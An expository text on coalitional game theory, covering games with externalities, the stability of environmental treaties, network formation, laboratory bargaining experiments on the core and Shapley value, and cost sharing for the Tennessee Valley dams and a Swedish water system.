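The core and the measures of distance from it all treat what each coalition could earn by leaving as fixed. Serrano notes that this assumes outsiders can't prevent a coalition from getting its worth. The assumption suits the three firms but fails for pollution, because a country that stops cooperating still benefits if its neighbours keep the air clean. It also fails for many mergers, since the profit of two merged firms depends on whether their rivals merge too.

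### The partition function

Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, gave a coalition S a separate worth for each way the other players might group themselves. This worth is V(S, π), where π is a partition of all the players that includes S. If V(S, π) is the same for every such π, it reduces to the ordinary worth v(S).

Suppose four countries share the same air. Each gains 1 from every unit of pollution that any of them abates, and abating q units costs a country q²/2, so its marginal cost is q. A country acting alone abates until its marginal cost equals its own gain of 1, which happens at 1 unit. In a coalition of s countries, each unit abated brings the members a total gain of s, so each member abates s units.

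| Arrangement | Total abatement | Payoff to each coalition member | Payoff to each lone country | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 16 | 8 | – | 32 |
| Three together, one alone | 10 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 26 |
| Two pairs | 8 | 6 | – | 24 |
| One pair, two alone | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 19 |
| All alone | 4 | – | 3.5 | 14 |

The efficient partition is the grand coalition, in which each country gets 8. A country that leaves gets 9.5 if the other three stay together and 3.5 if they split up. Whether the agreement is stable therefore depends on how a country considering leaving expects the others to react.

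If the other countries would stay together after one left, each country would need at least 9.5 to remain. That adds up to 38, but there is only 32 to share, so the core is empty. If the others would split up instead, a country leaving alone could get only 3.5, a pair 8 and a group of three 16.5. Equal shares give them 8, 16 and 24, which is well inside the core.

When outsiders merge in this game, they abate more, which helps a coalition. Economists call this a positive externality. With a negative externality, such as when rival firms become stronger competitors by merging, a coalition that breaks away does worse if the others stay together than if they split up.

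### Expectations about the outsiders

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, list the main assumptions that theorists have made about outsiders. Applied to one country leaving the full agreement, they give:

| What the leaver expects the others to do | Its payoff | Is there a stable division of the 32? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it as much as possible, by abating nothing | 0.5 | Yes |
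| Split up | 3.5 | Yes |
| Stay together | 9.5 | No |
| Regroup in whatever way is stable for them | 9.5 | No |

The first assumption is the cautious one behind Shapley's definition of worth. It is hard to believe here, because a lone country that abates nothing makes itself 0.5 worse off. The last assumption requires working backwards. After one country has left, the other three get 5.5 each if they stay together. If a second country left, it would also get 5.5, because the last two would stay together for 4 each rather than split up for 3.5. The second country would gain nothing by leaving, so the three stay together.

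Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let a coalition attach probabilities to the possible reactions instead of picking one. If a country thinks the others will stay together with probability p and otherwise split up completely, it expects 3.5 + 6p from leaving, so it stays if p is at most 0.75. With ten countries the limit is about 0.56, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of countries grows. For games with identical players, they find conditions under which the core is not empty. With positive externalities, as the number of players rises, coalitions must put less weight on outsiders forming a few large groups. They argue that this is plausible because coordination is harder among more players. But they don't require the beliefs to be correct, so an agreement that is stable under those beliefs could collapse once a member left and learned how the others really behave.

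*Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) compares prudent players, who leave only if they would gain however the others regrouped, with optimistic players, who leave if they would gain under some regrouping. Both kinds of expectation lead to the same stable outcomes if preferences satisfy a condition called order preservation. In the abatement game the outcomes differ, because a prudent country stays and earns 8, while an optimistic one leaves in the hope of earning 9.5.

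### Why stable agreements may be small

No outside authority can force a country to keep an environmental treaty. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore looks for agreements that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. A country deciding whether to leave assumes the remaining members will stay together and adjust their abatement.

Suppose one of s members leaves. By cutting its own abatement from s to 1, it saves (s² − 1)/2. It loses s − 1 in benefits from its own abatement, and another s − 1 because each remaining member abates one unit less. Its net gain is

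(s² − 1)/2 − 2(s − 1) = (s − 1)(s − 3)/2.

A member's gain from leaving is 1.5 with four members, 0 with three and −0.5 with two. A third country is indifferent between joining and staying out, and Barrett assumes it joins, so the stable agreement has three members. The formula for the gain doesn't contain the total number of countries, so the limit is the same whether there are four or two hundred.

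In a report for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, Barrett gives an example with ten countries. Their total net benefits are 38,000 without an agreement, 57,200 with a stable agreement among three of them and 200,000 with full cooperation. If a country leaves an agreement, the remaining members punish it by abating less. The punishment is credible because abating less is then their best choice, but it is too small to keep a large agreement stable.

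The limit of three depends on the form of the benefits and costs. For other forms in Barrett's report, the stable number is two, zero, or anything from zero to all of the countries. When many countries sign, full cooperation would add little to what they would do anyway. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, cite a later result that the agreement has at most four members if benefits and costs are both quadratic. Other theorists have found conditions under which a large agreement is stable even though the gains from cooperation are large, so Barrett's pessimistic conclusion does not hold in general.

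Countries that deal with each other repeatedly have another way to punish cheating. Suppose the four countries agree that if anyone cheats, all of them will act alone forever. A country that cheats gets 12.5 in that period, because the other three are still abating 4 units each, but only 3.5 in every later period. Compared with cooperating, it gains 4.5 once and then loses 4.5 in every later period, so it will not cheat if the next period's payoff counts at least half as much as this one's. The FAO report shows that this threshold is the same for any number of countries.

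Barrett objects that after one country cheats, all four would prefer to forgive it and return to 8 each. A potential cheat can foresee this, so the threat may not deter it. He therefore considers only punishments that the countries would not want to renegotiate. With quadratic benefits and costs proportional to abatement, these punishments can sustain full cooperation among a limited number of countries. In one set of calculations, lowering the cost of abatement by about a third raises the limit from 67 countries to 102 but more than halves the gain from cooperating.

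### Why an agreement of everyone may hold

Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*, assume that when a group leaves, each remaining country acts alone and does what is best for itself. Under this assumption, they prove that the core is not empty by constructing a division in it, with a coordinated abatement policy and payments between countries. *On the existence of a cooperative solution for a coalitional game with externalities* (2001) reaches the same conclusion from standard convexity assumptions alone, by showing that the game is balanced.

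One argument for their assumption is that the countries left behind act rationally once they are on their own. A lone country does best by abating 1 unit, so it would lose by abating nothing to hurt the leaver. The original agreement also required everyone's participation, so after a departure the others may see no reason to keep restraining themselves.

After one of the four countries leaves, the other three would be better off forming a smaller agreement than splitting up to punish the leaver. They get 5.5 each together and only 3.5 each apart. The treaty could require them to split up if a country leaves, but they would then have the same reason to renegotiate as in Barrett's repeated game.

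Barrett's assumption can also be unrealistic, because the leaver counts on the others to stay even when one of them would gain by leaving too. As Grabisch and colleagues recount, Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis considered this assumption too optimistic and the other "phobic". They proposed that countries look ahead to where a chain of departures would stop.

In an example with five countries, full cooperation pays each country 12.5. A country that leaves would get 16.5 if the other four stayed together, but one of those four could then raise its own payoff from 9 to 10.5 by leaving too. The remaining three would stay together, and the first country would end up with 10.5, less than the 12.5 it had under full cooperation. A country that foresees this therefore stays. With four countries, a country that looks ahead leaves, because the remaining three have no reason to follow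 and it keeps its payoff of 9.5.

Grabisch and colleagues mention that Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol and the United States from the Paris Agreement. The other members did not dissolve either treaty, which counts against the assumption that a single departure destroys all cooperation. But this evidence is weak if treaties with so many members require little more than countries would do anyway.

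Grabisch and colleagues also find that charging countries for leaving can make a larger agreement stable. A charge of 1.5 is enough in the four-country game, but with ten countries it would have to be 31.5, compared with the 50 each country receives under full cooperation. A government prepared to abandon the treaty might also refuse to pay the charge.

### Networks that people form in pairs

The same conflict between the best arrangement and the stable one appears when pairs of people form links. In *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, Jackson and Wolinsky (1996) assume that a new link needs both people's consent, but either can cut an existing one. A network is pairwise stable if nobody gains by cutting a link and no two people can add one that benefits at least one of them and harms neither.

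In one of their models, researchers divide their time equally among joint projects. If i has nᵢ projects and j has nⱼ, a project between them is worth

1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ + 1/(nᵢnⱼ)

to each. Four researchers do best in total by working in two separate pairs, which gives each of them 3. But if one researcher from each pair starts a project together, those two get 3.25 each, while their original partners fall to 2. The only stable network has everyone working with everyone else, and each researcher then gets 2⅓. They form too many links because those who agree to a new project ignore the time it takes from their existing partners.

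People can also form too few links. Suppose direct contact is worth 50 to each person, contact through one intermediary is worth 25, and each link costs 55 to each person it joins. Three people do best in total if one of them links to the other two. The outer two get 50 + 25 − 55 = 20 each, but the middle person gets 100 − 110 = −10 and will cut the links. In general, a star-shaped network like this can be the most valuable one, but without payments it is unstable whenever a link costs each person more than the direct contact is worth.

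If each outer person paid the middle one 10, all three would gain 10. But payments can create a different problem. If a link costs only 30, the star is still best, with a total of 130. Jackson and Wolinsky consider a rule under which two people gain equally from the link between them. It gives the middle person 56⅔ and the outer two 36⅔ each. The outer two can avoid paying an intermediary and get 40 each by adding a direct link, but this reduces the total to 120.

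Jackson and Wolinsky prove that no rule for sharing the proceeds avoids such conflicts in every network problem with three or more people, as long as the rule meets two conditions. It must ignore people's names, and each connected group must share exactly what it produces. Suppose three people earn 60 with one link, 66 with two and 60 with three:

1. With one link, the two people it joins get 30 each. With three links, everyone gets 20.
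2. In the best network, with two links, the middle person must get at least 30, or they would cut one link.
3. That leaves at most 36 for the outer two, or 18 each. They would rather link to each other and get 20.

The conflict disappears if all three people always share the total equally, because everyone then wants the total to be as large as possible. But someone with no links would still get 20 when the other two earned 60. The conflict can also disappear when each connected group splits its own earnings equally. A best network is then stable as long as joining two groups never lowers the average in either of them. That condition fails here, because adding the third person to a linked pair lowers the average from 30 to 22. A similar comparison of averages made the four-member workshop unstable.

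### Teams that work hardest and break up

An organization may choose its teams to make people compete hard, but the competition doesn't necessarily benefit its members. In *When an effort-maximizing team architecture is unstable*, Chen and Wang (2026) study teams whose chance of winning a contest equals their share of the total effort. After the teams form, one randomly chosen member of each does the work and bears its cost. The pay rule sets q, the concentration of rewards, which ranges from 0, where the members share a prize equally, to 1, where the working member takes it all.

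In an example with six people in two teams of three, the prize is 100 per team member, so either team would win 300. If q is 1, the total effort is 150 and each person expects to gain 25. If one member of the first team and two members of the second then form a new team of three, they leave behind a pair, who can win only 200, and a single person, for whom competing isn't worthwhile. The total effort falls to 120. The three who regrouped now expect 36 each instead of 25, so they have good reason to move. The pair expect 16 each and the last person gets nothing. The move is bad for the organizer and lowers the combined payoff of the six from 150 to 140.

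Chen and Wang prove that when members leave identical teams to form another of the same kind, they gain if and only if total effort falls. Their new team has the same size and prize as their old ones, so only the strength of the opposition changes. If the existing structure produces more total effort than any other and such a move is possible, members have a reason to break it up. The general result assumes that each additional unit of effort is at least as burdensome to a team as the last, that every team competes, and that the working member's reward is no more than the team's prize.

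With costs proportional to effort, two teams of three are stable only if q is at most 0.366, but they produce the most effort only if q is at least 0.5. Below 0.5, three pairs would produce more. The two ranges never overlap for equal teams of more than two people. For pairs, they meet only at q = 1/(N − 2), where N is the number of people. At that value, the group that might leave is indifferent between leaving and staying. Chen and Wang find the same pattern when costs are quadratic and prizes rise with the square of team size.

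These results also assume that people left behind stay in what remains of their old teams, and they depend on who may recruit whom. In both versions of the model, two teams of three are safe at any q if a new team can recruit from only one existing team. If it can recruit from both, the organizer has to lower q to 0.366 to keep the teams together, and total effort is then about 87 instead of 150.

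## What people do in bargaining experiments

People dividing real money may not choose the Shapley value or a division in the core. In 1954 Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, John Nash and Evar Nering tested this by telling volunteers what each coalition could earn and letting them bargain informally. De Clippel and Rozen (2019), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, count their paper among the earliest in experimental economics.

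In 1977 Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth used a game like the market with one left glove and two right gloves. The core gives the indispensable player everything, and the Shapley value gives that player two thirds. *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024) reports that the results were close to the Shapley value and that the indispensable player got less when the players could communicate more.

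### When do all three agree?

Shinoda and Funaki ran 12 sessions with 30 students each at Waseda University in Tokyo. Groups of three played the firms A, B and C and had five minutes to agree on a coalition and a division. Anyone could make an offer at any time, and everyone could see it. Players had to wait 15 seconds before accepting an offer, which gave the others time to make a better one. The round ended as soon as every member of a proposed coalition agreed, and anyone left out got nothing. In most sessions the players had new partners and new roles each round.

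Each student played ten superadditive games, which gave 1,200 negotiations in total. In every game the three firms could earn 120 together and nothing alone. All three agreed in only 367 negotiations, 285 of the 600 in games with a core and 82 of the 600 in games without one. Shinoda and Funaki conclude that the existence of a core strongly encourages the grand coalition. However, the games also differ in how much A can earn with a single partner:

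| A and B / A and C could earn | B and C could earn | Core | All three agreed, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 / 100 | 90 | Empty | 19 |
| 120 / 100 | 70 | Empty | 12 |
| 120 / 100 | 50 | Empty | 11 |
| 120 / 100 | 30 | Empty | 14 |
| 100 / 90 | 70 (Game IV) | Empty | 26 |
| 100 / 90 | 50 (Game III) | One division | 31 |
| 100 / 90 | 30 | Many divisions | 31 |
| 90 / 70 | 50 (Game II) | Many divisions | 63 |
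| 90 / 70 | 30 | Many divisions | 51 |
| 70 / 50 | 30 (Game I) | Many divisions | 109 |

Games III and IV differ only in what B and C could earn together. That difference gives Game III a core, but Game III produced only five more grand coalitions than Game IV, which could easily be chance. The number rose much more when the pairs that included A became less profitable. Most of the apparent effect of the core may therefore come from A's weaker incentive to leave someone out.

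Shinoda and Funaki note that in the first four games, A and B can earn the full 120 without C, so they have nothing to gain by including C. To check whether this explained the result, Shinoda and Funaki added two games that had no core and in which A and B could earn only 100. All three players agreed in only 5 of 40 groups, and the other 35 formed pairs.

When A and B can earn 120 by themselves, forming a pair is efficient, and 284 groups did so. Another 549 groups (46 percent of the total) earned less than the 120 available. The grand coalition was always efficient, but players often did not choose it.

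### How the three divide the money

When all three agreed in a game with a core, their division was in the core 65 percent of the time. The share varied widely between games:

| Game | All three agreed | Division in the core | In the equal division core | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 109 | 109 | 109 | 69 |
| II | 63 | 37 | 48 | 13 |
| III | 31 | 1 | 20 | 8 |
| IV | 26 | None exists | 16 | 6 |

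Without Game I, the share of agreements in the core falls to 76 of 176, or 43 percent. Every agreement in Game I was in the core, but the game is an easy test because its core contains the equal split and about 42 percent of all possible divisions. Game II is better evidence for the core, because 59 percent of agreements fell inside it even though it covers only 6 percent of the possible divisions. In Game III, where players had to find exactly (70, 30, 20), only one group did.

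Many of the other agreements were in the equal division core, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1972. A division is in it if no coalition can make all its members better off by splitting its own worth equally. In Game III, (50, 50, 20) is outside the ordinary core because A and C together get 70 but could leave, earn 90 and take 55 and 35. It is still in the equal division core. An equal split of the 90 would give A only 45, less than A's current 50, and no other coalition can improve on (50, 50, 20) with an equal split either.

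The equal division core always contains the ordinary core, and in these ten games it was never empty. It included 262 of the 367 agreements among all three players, or 71 percent. But it also permits many more divisions than the core does. In Game II it covers about 46 percent of all possible divisions, so the 48 of 63 agreements that fell inside it are weaker evidence for it than the 37 inside the much smaller core are for the core.

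Of the 367 agreements, 148 were equal splits. In another 115, A and B got the same amount and C got less. Only 73 followed the order of bargaining strength, with A getting the most and C the least. Outside Game I, 79 groups agreed on (40, 40, 40) although A and B could have left and received at least 45 points each. In Game II, leaving would have gained them 5 points each, worth about ten US cents.

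### The pair that players overlooked

When only two players agreed, they were usually A and B, who paired up 520 times. A and C paired up about half as often, and B and C hardly ever did.

Competition for A explains why A sometimes joined C, although A and B could always earn more together. In Game II, B might offer A 45, an equal split of their 90. To beat that, C has to give A at least 46 of their 70 and keep at most 24. C would do better to split 50 equally with B, for 25 each, and B would gain even more, since B would otherwise get nothing. The only division between A and C that no such equal split can beat is 45 for A and 25 for C, and just one of the 14 pairs chose it.

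More than nine tenths of the agreements between A and C that fell outside the equal division core did so because B and C would both have earned more by splitting their own coalition's value equally. The same was true of 24 of the 27 such agreements between A and B. Shinoda and Funaki suggest that C worried so much about A and B leaving together that C forgot about joining B. Since B and C could earn less than any other pair, both may have assumed that their coalition would never form.

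The players mostly ignored what B and C could earn together, which the core takes into account. This helped A, because B and C kept outbidding each other instead of making a deal. It also fits the small differences between games in which only the joint worth of B and C changed.

### Elected dividers and repeated meetings

Nash and colleagues (2012) used the same ten games with a different procedure. The players first voted for one another. The winner then divided the money, and the others couldn't refuse the division. Nearly all groups formed the grand coalition, and more than half of those split the money equally, compared with 40 percent in Tokyo.

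Under this procedure, A and B can't walk away from a division they dislike, which removes the threat that matters for the core. The same three people also played together for 40 rounds in fixed roles, so anyone who took too much could expect the others to retaliate. In most of the Tokyo sessions, by contrast, A and B could leave C out without playing with C again.

Shinoda and Funaki tested part of this explanation by keeping some groups together and giving some players a chat window. Keeping groups together had no clear effect on its own. Chat raised the probability of a grand coalition by about 14 percentage points, and by about another 16 points when the group stayed together. Some groups used the chat to plan later rounds, so talking may help most when people expect to meet again.

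### Bargaining with an indispensable player

Lu and Stancsics let 144 students in Zurich negotiate by chat. In the main games, player A was indispensable. All three players could earn 100 together, and A could earn a smaller amount with either of the other two. A computer task partly determined who became A, so that the stronger position would seem earned. The amount A could earn with one partner varied between sessions:

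| A and one partner could earn | A's Shapley value | A under the nucleolus | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 34 |
| 30 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 35 |
| 90 | 63.3 | 90 | 41 |

Equal splits were the most common result in all three versions. When a pair could earn only 10 or 30, equal splits were consistent with the core, because a pair that left would have less to share than the two players already had. When a pair could earn 90, every division in the core gave A at least 80, but A got only about half of that on average.

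Lu and Stancsics think the nucleolus describes the pattern better than the Shapley value, because A's payoff hardly changed between 10 and 30 and then rose at 90. But the nucleolus's prediction for A's payoff at 90 is also the furthest off. The Shapley value predicts an increase of less than 7 points between 10 and 30, and with so many groups splitting equally, the experiment could have missed an increase that small.

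Player A got more than 50 only in deals that left out one of the other two players. Some players proposed three-way deals that gave A a large share, but no group accepted one. In several groups, the two weaker players competed to make A a better offer until the last few seconds, and the winner's deal with A wasted 10 of the available 100.

Even so, all three players in Zurich usually reached an agreement. In the most similar Tokyo game, where A's pairs could earn 100 and 90 of the 120, all three agreed only 31 times out of 120. The rules may explain much of this difference. In Zurich, players could change their minds until the five minutes were over, so someone who was about to be left out could keep bidding. In Tokyo, the first complete agreement ended the round. The Zurich students also wrote about 25 messages per negotiation, while the Tokyo students wrote very few even when they had a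 chat window. Comparing the experiments can't show which of these two differences mattered more.

### Procedures meant to produce the Shapley value

In *An experimental Nash program* (2023), Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues report an experiment in Osaka that compared strict bargaining procedures with looser versions. One strict procedure was Hart and Mas-Colell's, in a form where a rejected proposer always drops out. The other, by Eyal Winter, asks players to state in turn how much they want for joining a coalition. A coalition can form once its members' demands total no more than its worth.

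In theory, both procedures lead to the grand coalition and, on average, to the Shapley value, but a single negotiation can end very unequally. If the players in Game I speak in the order A, B, C under Winter's procedure, the theory predicts demands of 90, 30 and 0. C would get nothing because the draw put C last.

The looser procedures let everyone make and change offers or demands for at least five minutes. Participants played four different games in groups of four, and each game had a core. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in full cooperation. In one game, a player added nothing to any coalition, so an agreement among the other three counts as full cooperation.

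| Procedure | Based on demands | Based on offers |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 62% |
| Loose, without chat | 70% | 69% |
| Loose, with chat | 76% | 79% |

The difference between strict and loose offers was clear in only two of the four games. Where the looser procedures did better, it was because players could revise an offer that others disliked, not because their first offers were more acceptable. In one game, the first offer led to full cooperation in 63 percent of negotiations under the strict procedure and 27 percent under the loose one without chat. By the end, full cooperation under that loose procedure had reached 77 percent.

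Neither strict procedure produced the Shapley value in practice. In every game, under both the strict and the looser rules, the player with the highest Shapley value got less than that value on average. Chat moved the results further towards equality. In the same game under loose offers, half of the agreements among all four players were equal splits without chat, compared with 34 of 39 with chat.

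### What outsiders consider fair

Bargaining results reflect both what people think is fair and what they can get. To separate the two, de Clippel and Rozen asked 286 observers to divide money among three other people. The observers' pay didn't depend on the division, and nobody could threaten to leave.

In one version, the recipients answered quiz questions to earn objects that were valuable in combination. In another, they got the objects at random. In both, one observer's decision determined what the recipients were paid. In the third version, the recipients were imaginary musicians. One trio could earn $900, while its three duos could earn $800, $600 and $400. The Shapley value is (400, 300, 200), and the only division in the core is (500, 300, 100). On average, observers chose about (374, 296, 231).

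Nearly all the average choices were close to a mixture of the Shapley value and equal division. The Shapley value had a weight of 0.37 both with and without the quiz, and 0.61 for the musicians. The quiz may have made no difference because observers didn't know how hard it was. The higher weight for the musicians suggests that people reward contributions more when they can picture what each person does, although the decisions about the musicians had no consequences for anyone.

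Few observers held exactly the average view. In the quiz version, about 38 percent of observers were closest to equal division and only 5 percent to the pure Shapley value, with most of the rest in between. The nucleolus best described no more than about 8 percent of observers in any version. The averages exclude 12 people who divided the money unequally even when all three recipients were interchangeable.

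In one game, which again had the structure of the glove market, the observers gave the indispensable recipient 44 to 54 percent of the money, less than the Shapley value of two thirds. If Murnighan and Roth's players did end up near the Shapley value, they gave the indispensable player more than these observers later thought fair.

### Do people accept the Shapley axioms?

**Symmetry** has the most support. Observers gave interchangeable recipients nearly equal amounts on average, and the Zurich players usually did too, unless they left one of them out.

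**Additivity** described observers' decisions well but bargaining outcomes poorly. Two of de Clippel and Rozen's games differed only in that all three recipients together could earn $30 more. Additivity and an equal split of the extra money imply that each recipient should get $10 more. With the quiz, the average payments rose from (17.70, 11.42, 10.88) to (27.71, 21.57, 20.72). In Zurich, A's payoff rose faster between 30 and 90 than between 10 and 30, but additivity requires a constant rate. This is likely because threatening to leave someone out doesn't work until a pair can earn more than its members would get from an equal split.

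**The null-player axiom** has the least support. In another Zurich game, two players could earn 100 together and the third added nothing. The Shapley value, the core and the nucleolus all give the third player 0, but 48 of 60 groups gave that player something, and the average was 20. De Clippel and Rozen's observers gave a recipient who added nothing 16 to 22 percent of the money.

The Osaka players were less generous than those in Zurich. Under the looser procedures, the three productive players made an agreement without the unproductive fourth in 108 of 172 negotiations, and only 20 agreements included all four. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's strict procedure, 18 of 40 included all four, but there the proposer had to include everyone and would drop out if anyone refused. Proposers may therefore have paid the unproductive player to get their consent rather than out of generosity. The Osaka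 students also exchanged fewer than five messages per negotiation even when they could chat, so the unproductive player had less chance to win sympathy than in Zurich.

The Zurich participants' survey answers had little connection with their own proposals. They strongly supported efficiency, but 12 groups threw away a point so that everyone could have exactly 33. They also supported the principle that no group should be able to do better by leaving, but they often broke it. Lu and Stancsics warn that some participants may not have understood the questions.

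### How far the results carry

The sums were small. The Tokyo students earned about $13 for 90 minutes. In Zurich, an indispensable player who accepted a third instead of the 80 that the core required gave up about 5.60 francs in that round, a noticeable amount compared with average earnings of 30 francs. The owners of a firm might be less willing to give up a similar share of several million.

Experience may also matter. In Tokyo, equal splits were most common in the early rounds, and divisions between two players became more unequal as the session went on. But in Zurich, people treated the player who added nothing much the same in the last round as in earlier ones. Neither experiment gave people more than ten paid rounds, so they can't show what experienced negotiators would do.

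The experimenters also gave the players unusually good information, telling them what every coalition could earn, and enforced every agreement. Even then, with just three pairs to consider, the players tended to overlook one. Larger groups, with more coalitions to check and less certainty about each one's worth, could more easily miss both a stable division and a chance to leave.

### Wrong predictions and wrong standards

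The experiments are evidence against using the core to predict outcomes when the core is small or an equal split is far outside it, and against using the Shapley value or the nucleolus when one player is much stronger than the others. They do not show that the Shapley value is unfair. If A gets more because B and C overlook their best alternative, the result is weak evidence of what A deserves.

The observers' choices are more relevant to fairness. They partly support the Shapley value, because people reward contributions, but most also want some equality, and few think an unproductive member should get nothing, as the null-player axiom requires. Someone who accepts the axiom can reply that these opinions are wrong, but a group that adopts it should still expect objections.

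Bargainers often split equally, and this is unlikely to be only because an equal split is easy to suggest and agree on. The observers decided alone, with nobody to persuade, and still moved towards equality when contributions were unequal, so fairness may also play a part.

When a group agrees on a division outside the core, how long the agreement lasts may depend on why its members accepted it. If A and B choose (40, 40, 40) in Game II because they think it is fair to C, they may keep to it even though they know they could get 45 each by leaving. If they haven't noticed this option, the agreement may last only until someone points it out.

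## Sharing the costs and gains of real projects

Engineers had to divide the cost of shared projects before game theory existed, and some of their rules came close to its tests.

### Dams on the Tennessee River

In 1933 the US Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public corporation that built dams for navigation, flood control and electric power. One dam can serve all three purposes, and much of its cost can't be attributed to any one of them. How the cost was divided mattered because electricity customers paid for the power, while taxpayers paid for the rest. In govinfo's *Allocation and charge of value and cost of plants to particular objects*, the statute required TVA's board to decide how much of the cost of its early dams and steam plants to charge to flood control, navigation, fertilizer, national defense and power.

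TVA considered thirteen methods and chose one called "alternative justifiable expenditure". From 1938 it estimated the cost of three imaginary systems, each of which would achieve the same results as the real dams for one purpose only. Each purpose first paid its direct costs, meaning the costs of things that served it alone. The three then shared the joint costs in proportion to the difference between the cost of a separate system and the direct costs. For 16 dams in the mid-1940s, the figures in millions of dollars were:

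| Purpose | Separate system | Direct costs | Difference | Share of joint costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 225.5 | 41.3 | 184.3 | 30.2% |
| Flood control | 227.7 | 47.3 | 180.4 | 29.5% |
| Power | 374.9 | 128.6 | 246.3 | 40.3% |

Under this rule, no purpose pays more than a separate system for it would cost, as long as the joint costs are at most $611 million, the sum of the differences. If the joint costs were $400 million, navigation would pay $161.9 million, flood control $165.4 million and power $289.9 million. But if a system for navigation and flood control without power would cost only $300 million, those two purposes would together be paying $27.3 million too much. TVA's rule doesn't use the costs of such pairs, so applying it wouldn't reveal the overcharge.

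In a 1942 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, Joseph Ransmeier argued that no purpose should be charged more than it would cost to serve it separately. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto 1982) reports that he applied the same principle to groups of purposes. This principle is the stand-alone test, and Ransmeier used it 17 years before Gillies defined the core.

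Whether a rule like TVA's can overcharge a pair of purposes depends partly on what each purpose pays first. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, examine a version in which each purpose first pays its separable cost. This is its incremental cost, so it can include part of the cost of making a shared dam larger. They report that most of TVA's cost problems correspond to convex games. In such games, this version always passes the stand-alone test with up to four players but can fail with five or more.

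Direct costs don't offer the same protection. For example, the towns P, Q and R can share an electricity network for 140, and their costs also correspond to a convex game. If the towns have no direct costs, TVA's rule charges them in proportion to their separate costs of 40, 40 and 100. P and Q then pay 62.2 between them for a service they could have without R for 50. If the rule starts from separable costs instead, P and Q pay 22.9 each and R pays 94.3, and no town or pair pays more than it would on its own.

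A dam's purposes, such as navigation, can't be separated from the project, so a failed test here is evidence of a subsidy rather than a coming breakup. The choice of rule also affects only how the common costs are divided, and these are only part of the total. *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943), an engineering paper about TVA's first three dams, shows that large changes in the purposes' shares of common costs change their shares of the total much less. For example, if common costs are half the total, raising a purpose's share of them from 30 to 40 percent raises its share of the total by 5 percentage points.

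### Water for southern Sweden

Young and colleagues compared seven methods on a water supply system for 18 municipalities in Skåne, in southern Sweden. The municipalities could form 262,143 coalitions, so the researchers combined the municipalities into six groups based on location and existing pipelines, which left 63 possible coalitions. They designed a system to meet the demand that planners in 1970 had forecast for 1980, and calculated the cheapest way for each coalition to supply itself.

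The six groups would pay 108.61 million kronor in total if each supplied itself, and 83.82 million if they all cooperated. The table names each group after one of its towns and gives costs in millions of kronor:

| | Helsingborg | Kävlinge | Lund | Malmö | Trelleborg | Ängelholm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost alone | 17.08 | 10.91 | 15.88 | 20.81 | 21.98 | 21.95 |
| Separable cost | 9.85 | 0.82 | 6.40 | 12.89 | 14.06 | 17.36 |
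| **Charge under each method** | | | | | | |
| By population | 21.00 | 3.19 | 8.22 | 34.22 | 7.07 | 10.13 |
| By demand | 16.01 | 7.30 | 6.87 | 28.48 | 12.08 | 13.07 |
| Separable costs, then savings | 13.28 | 5.62 | 10.90 | 16.66 | 17.82 | 19.54 |
| Shapley value | 10.71 | 6.61 | 10.37 | 16.94 | 19.18 | 20.01 |
| Nucleolus | 12.06 | 5.00 | 8.61 | 18.32 | 19.49 | 20.35 |

Charging by population fails even the test for single groups. Malmö would pay 34.22 million for water it could supply itself for 20.81 million, and Helsingborg would also pay more than it would alone. Both have many people, but their water is cheap because each owns a system that draws on a nearby lake. Ängelholm and Trelleborg have fewer people but are far from the lakes, and they would pay less than they add to the total cost. Charging by demand would still overcharge Malmö.

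The third method, which US agencies used for reservoirs, is the separable-costs version of TVA's rule. After the groups have paid their separable costs, 22.44 million remains. They share it in proportion to the difference between cost alone and separable cost. Lund's difference is 9.48 out of a total of 47.23, so Lund pays

6.40 + 22.44 × 9.48/47.23 = 10.90.

No single group pays more than it would pay to supply itself, but Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund together pay 29.80 million and could supply themselves for 27.26 million. The method fails because it uses only the separable cost of each group on its own. Adding Malmö costs 12.89 million when Trelleborg already has a supply, and adding Trelleborg costs 14.06 million when Malmö does, but adding both costs 34.87 million.

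The Shapley value comes much closer. It charges Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund 27.69 million, only 0.43 million too much, and no other coalition pays more than it would on its own. The nucleolus charges the three 25.67 million and overcharges no coalition.

How much these failures matter depends on how accurate the cost estimates are. If the three groups' own system would cost just 2 percent more than estimated, the Shapley value would pass. An error of that size is quite possible, because Young and colleagues had no data on the cost of some treatment processes and had to estimate it. But a small error could not explain Malmö's charge by population, which is 64 percent above its cost alone.

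Suppose the joint system costs 4 million more than expected, while the costs of smaller systems stay the same. Kävlinge's charge then falls from 5.00 to 4.51 million under the nucleolus and from 5.62 to 5.46 million under the separable-costs method. Young and colleagues consider it unreasonable for a group to pay less because the project became more expensive. The Shapley value charges each group an extra 0.67 million. Young and colleagues prefer the proportional nucleolus, which spreads the overrun in proportion to what each group saves by cooperating.

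The overrun also empties the core. The total cost is now 87.82 million, and the other five groups could supply themselves without Helsingborg for 73.97 million, so Helsingborg must pay at least the difference, 13.85 million. By the same reasoning, Kävlinge must pay at least 4.82 million and Lund at least 10.40 million. These minimums add up to 29.07 million, but the three together could have supplied themselves for 27.26 million. An overrun of less than 5 percent is therefore enough to make stable charges impossible. But by the time the overrun appears, the groups may have given up their alternatives, so the three may be unable to leave.

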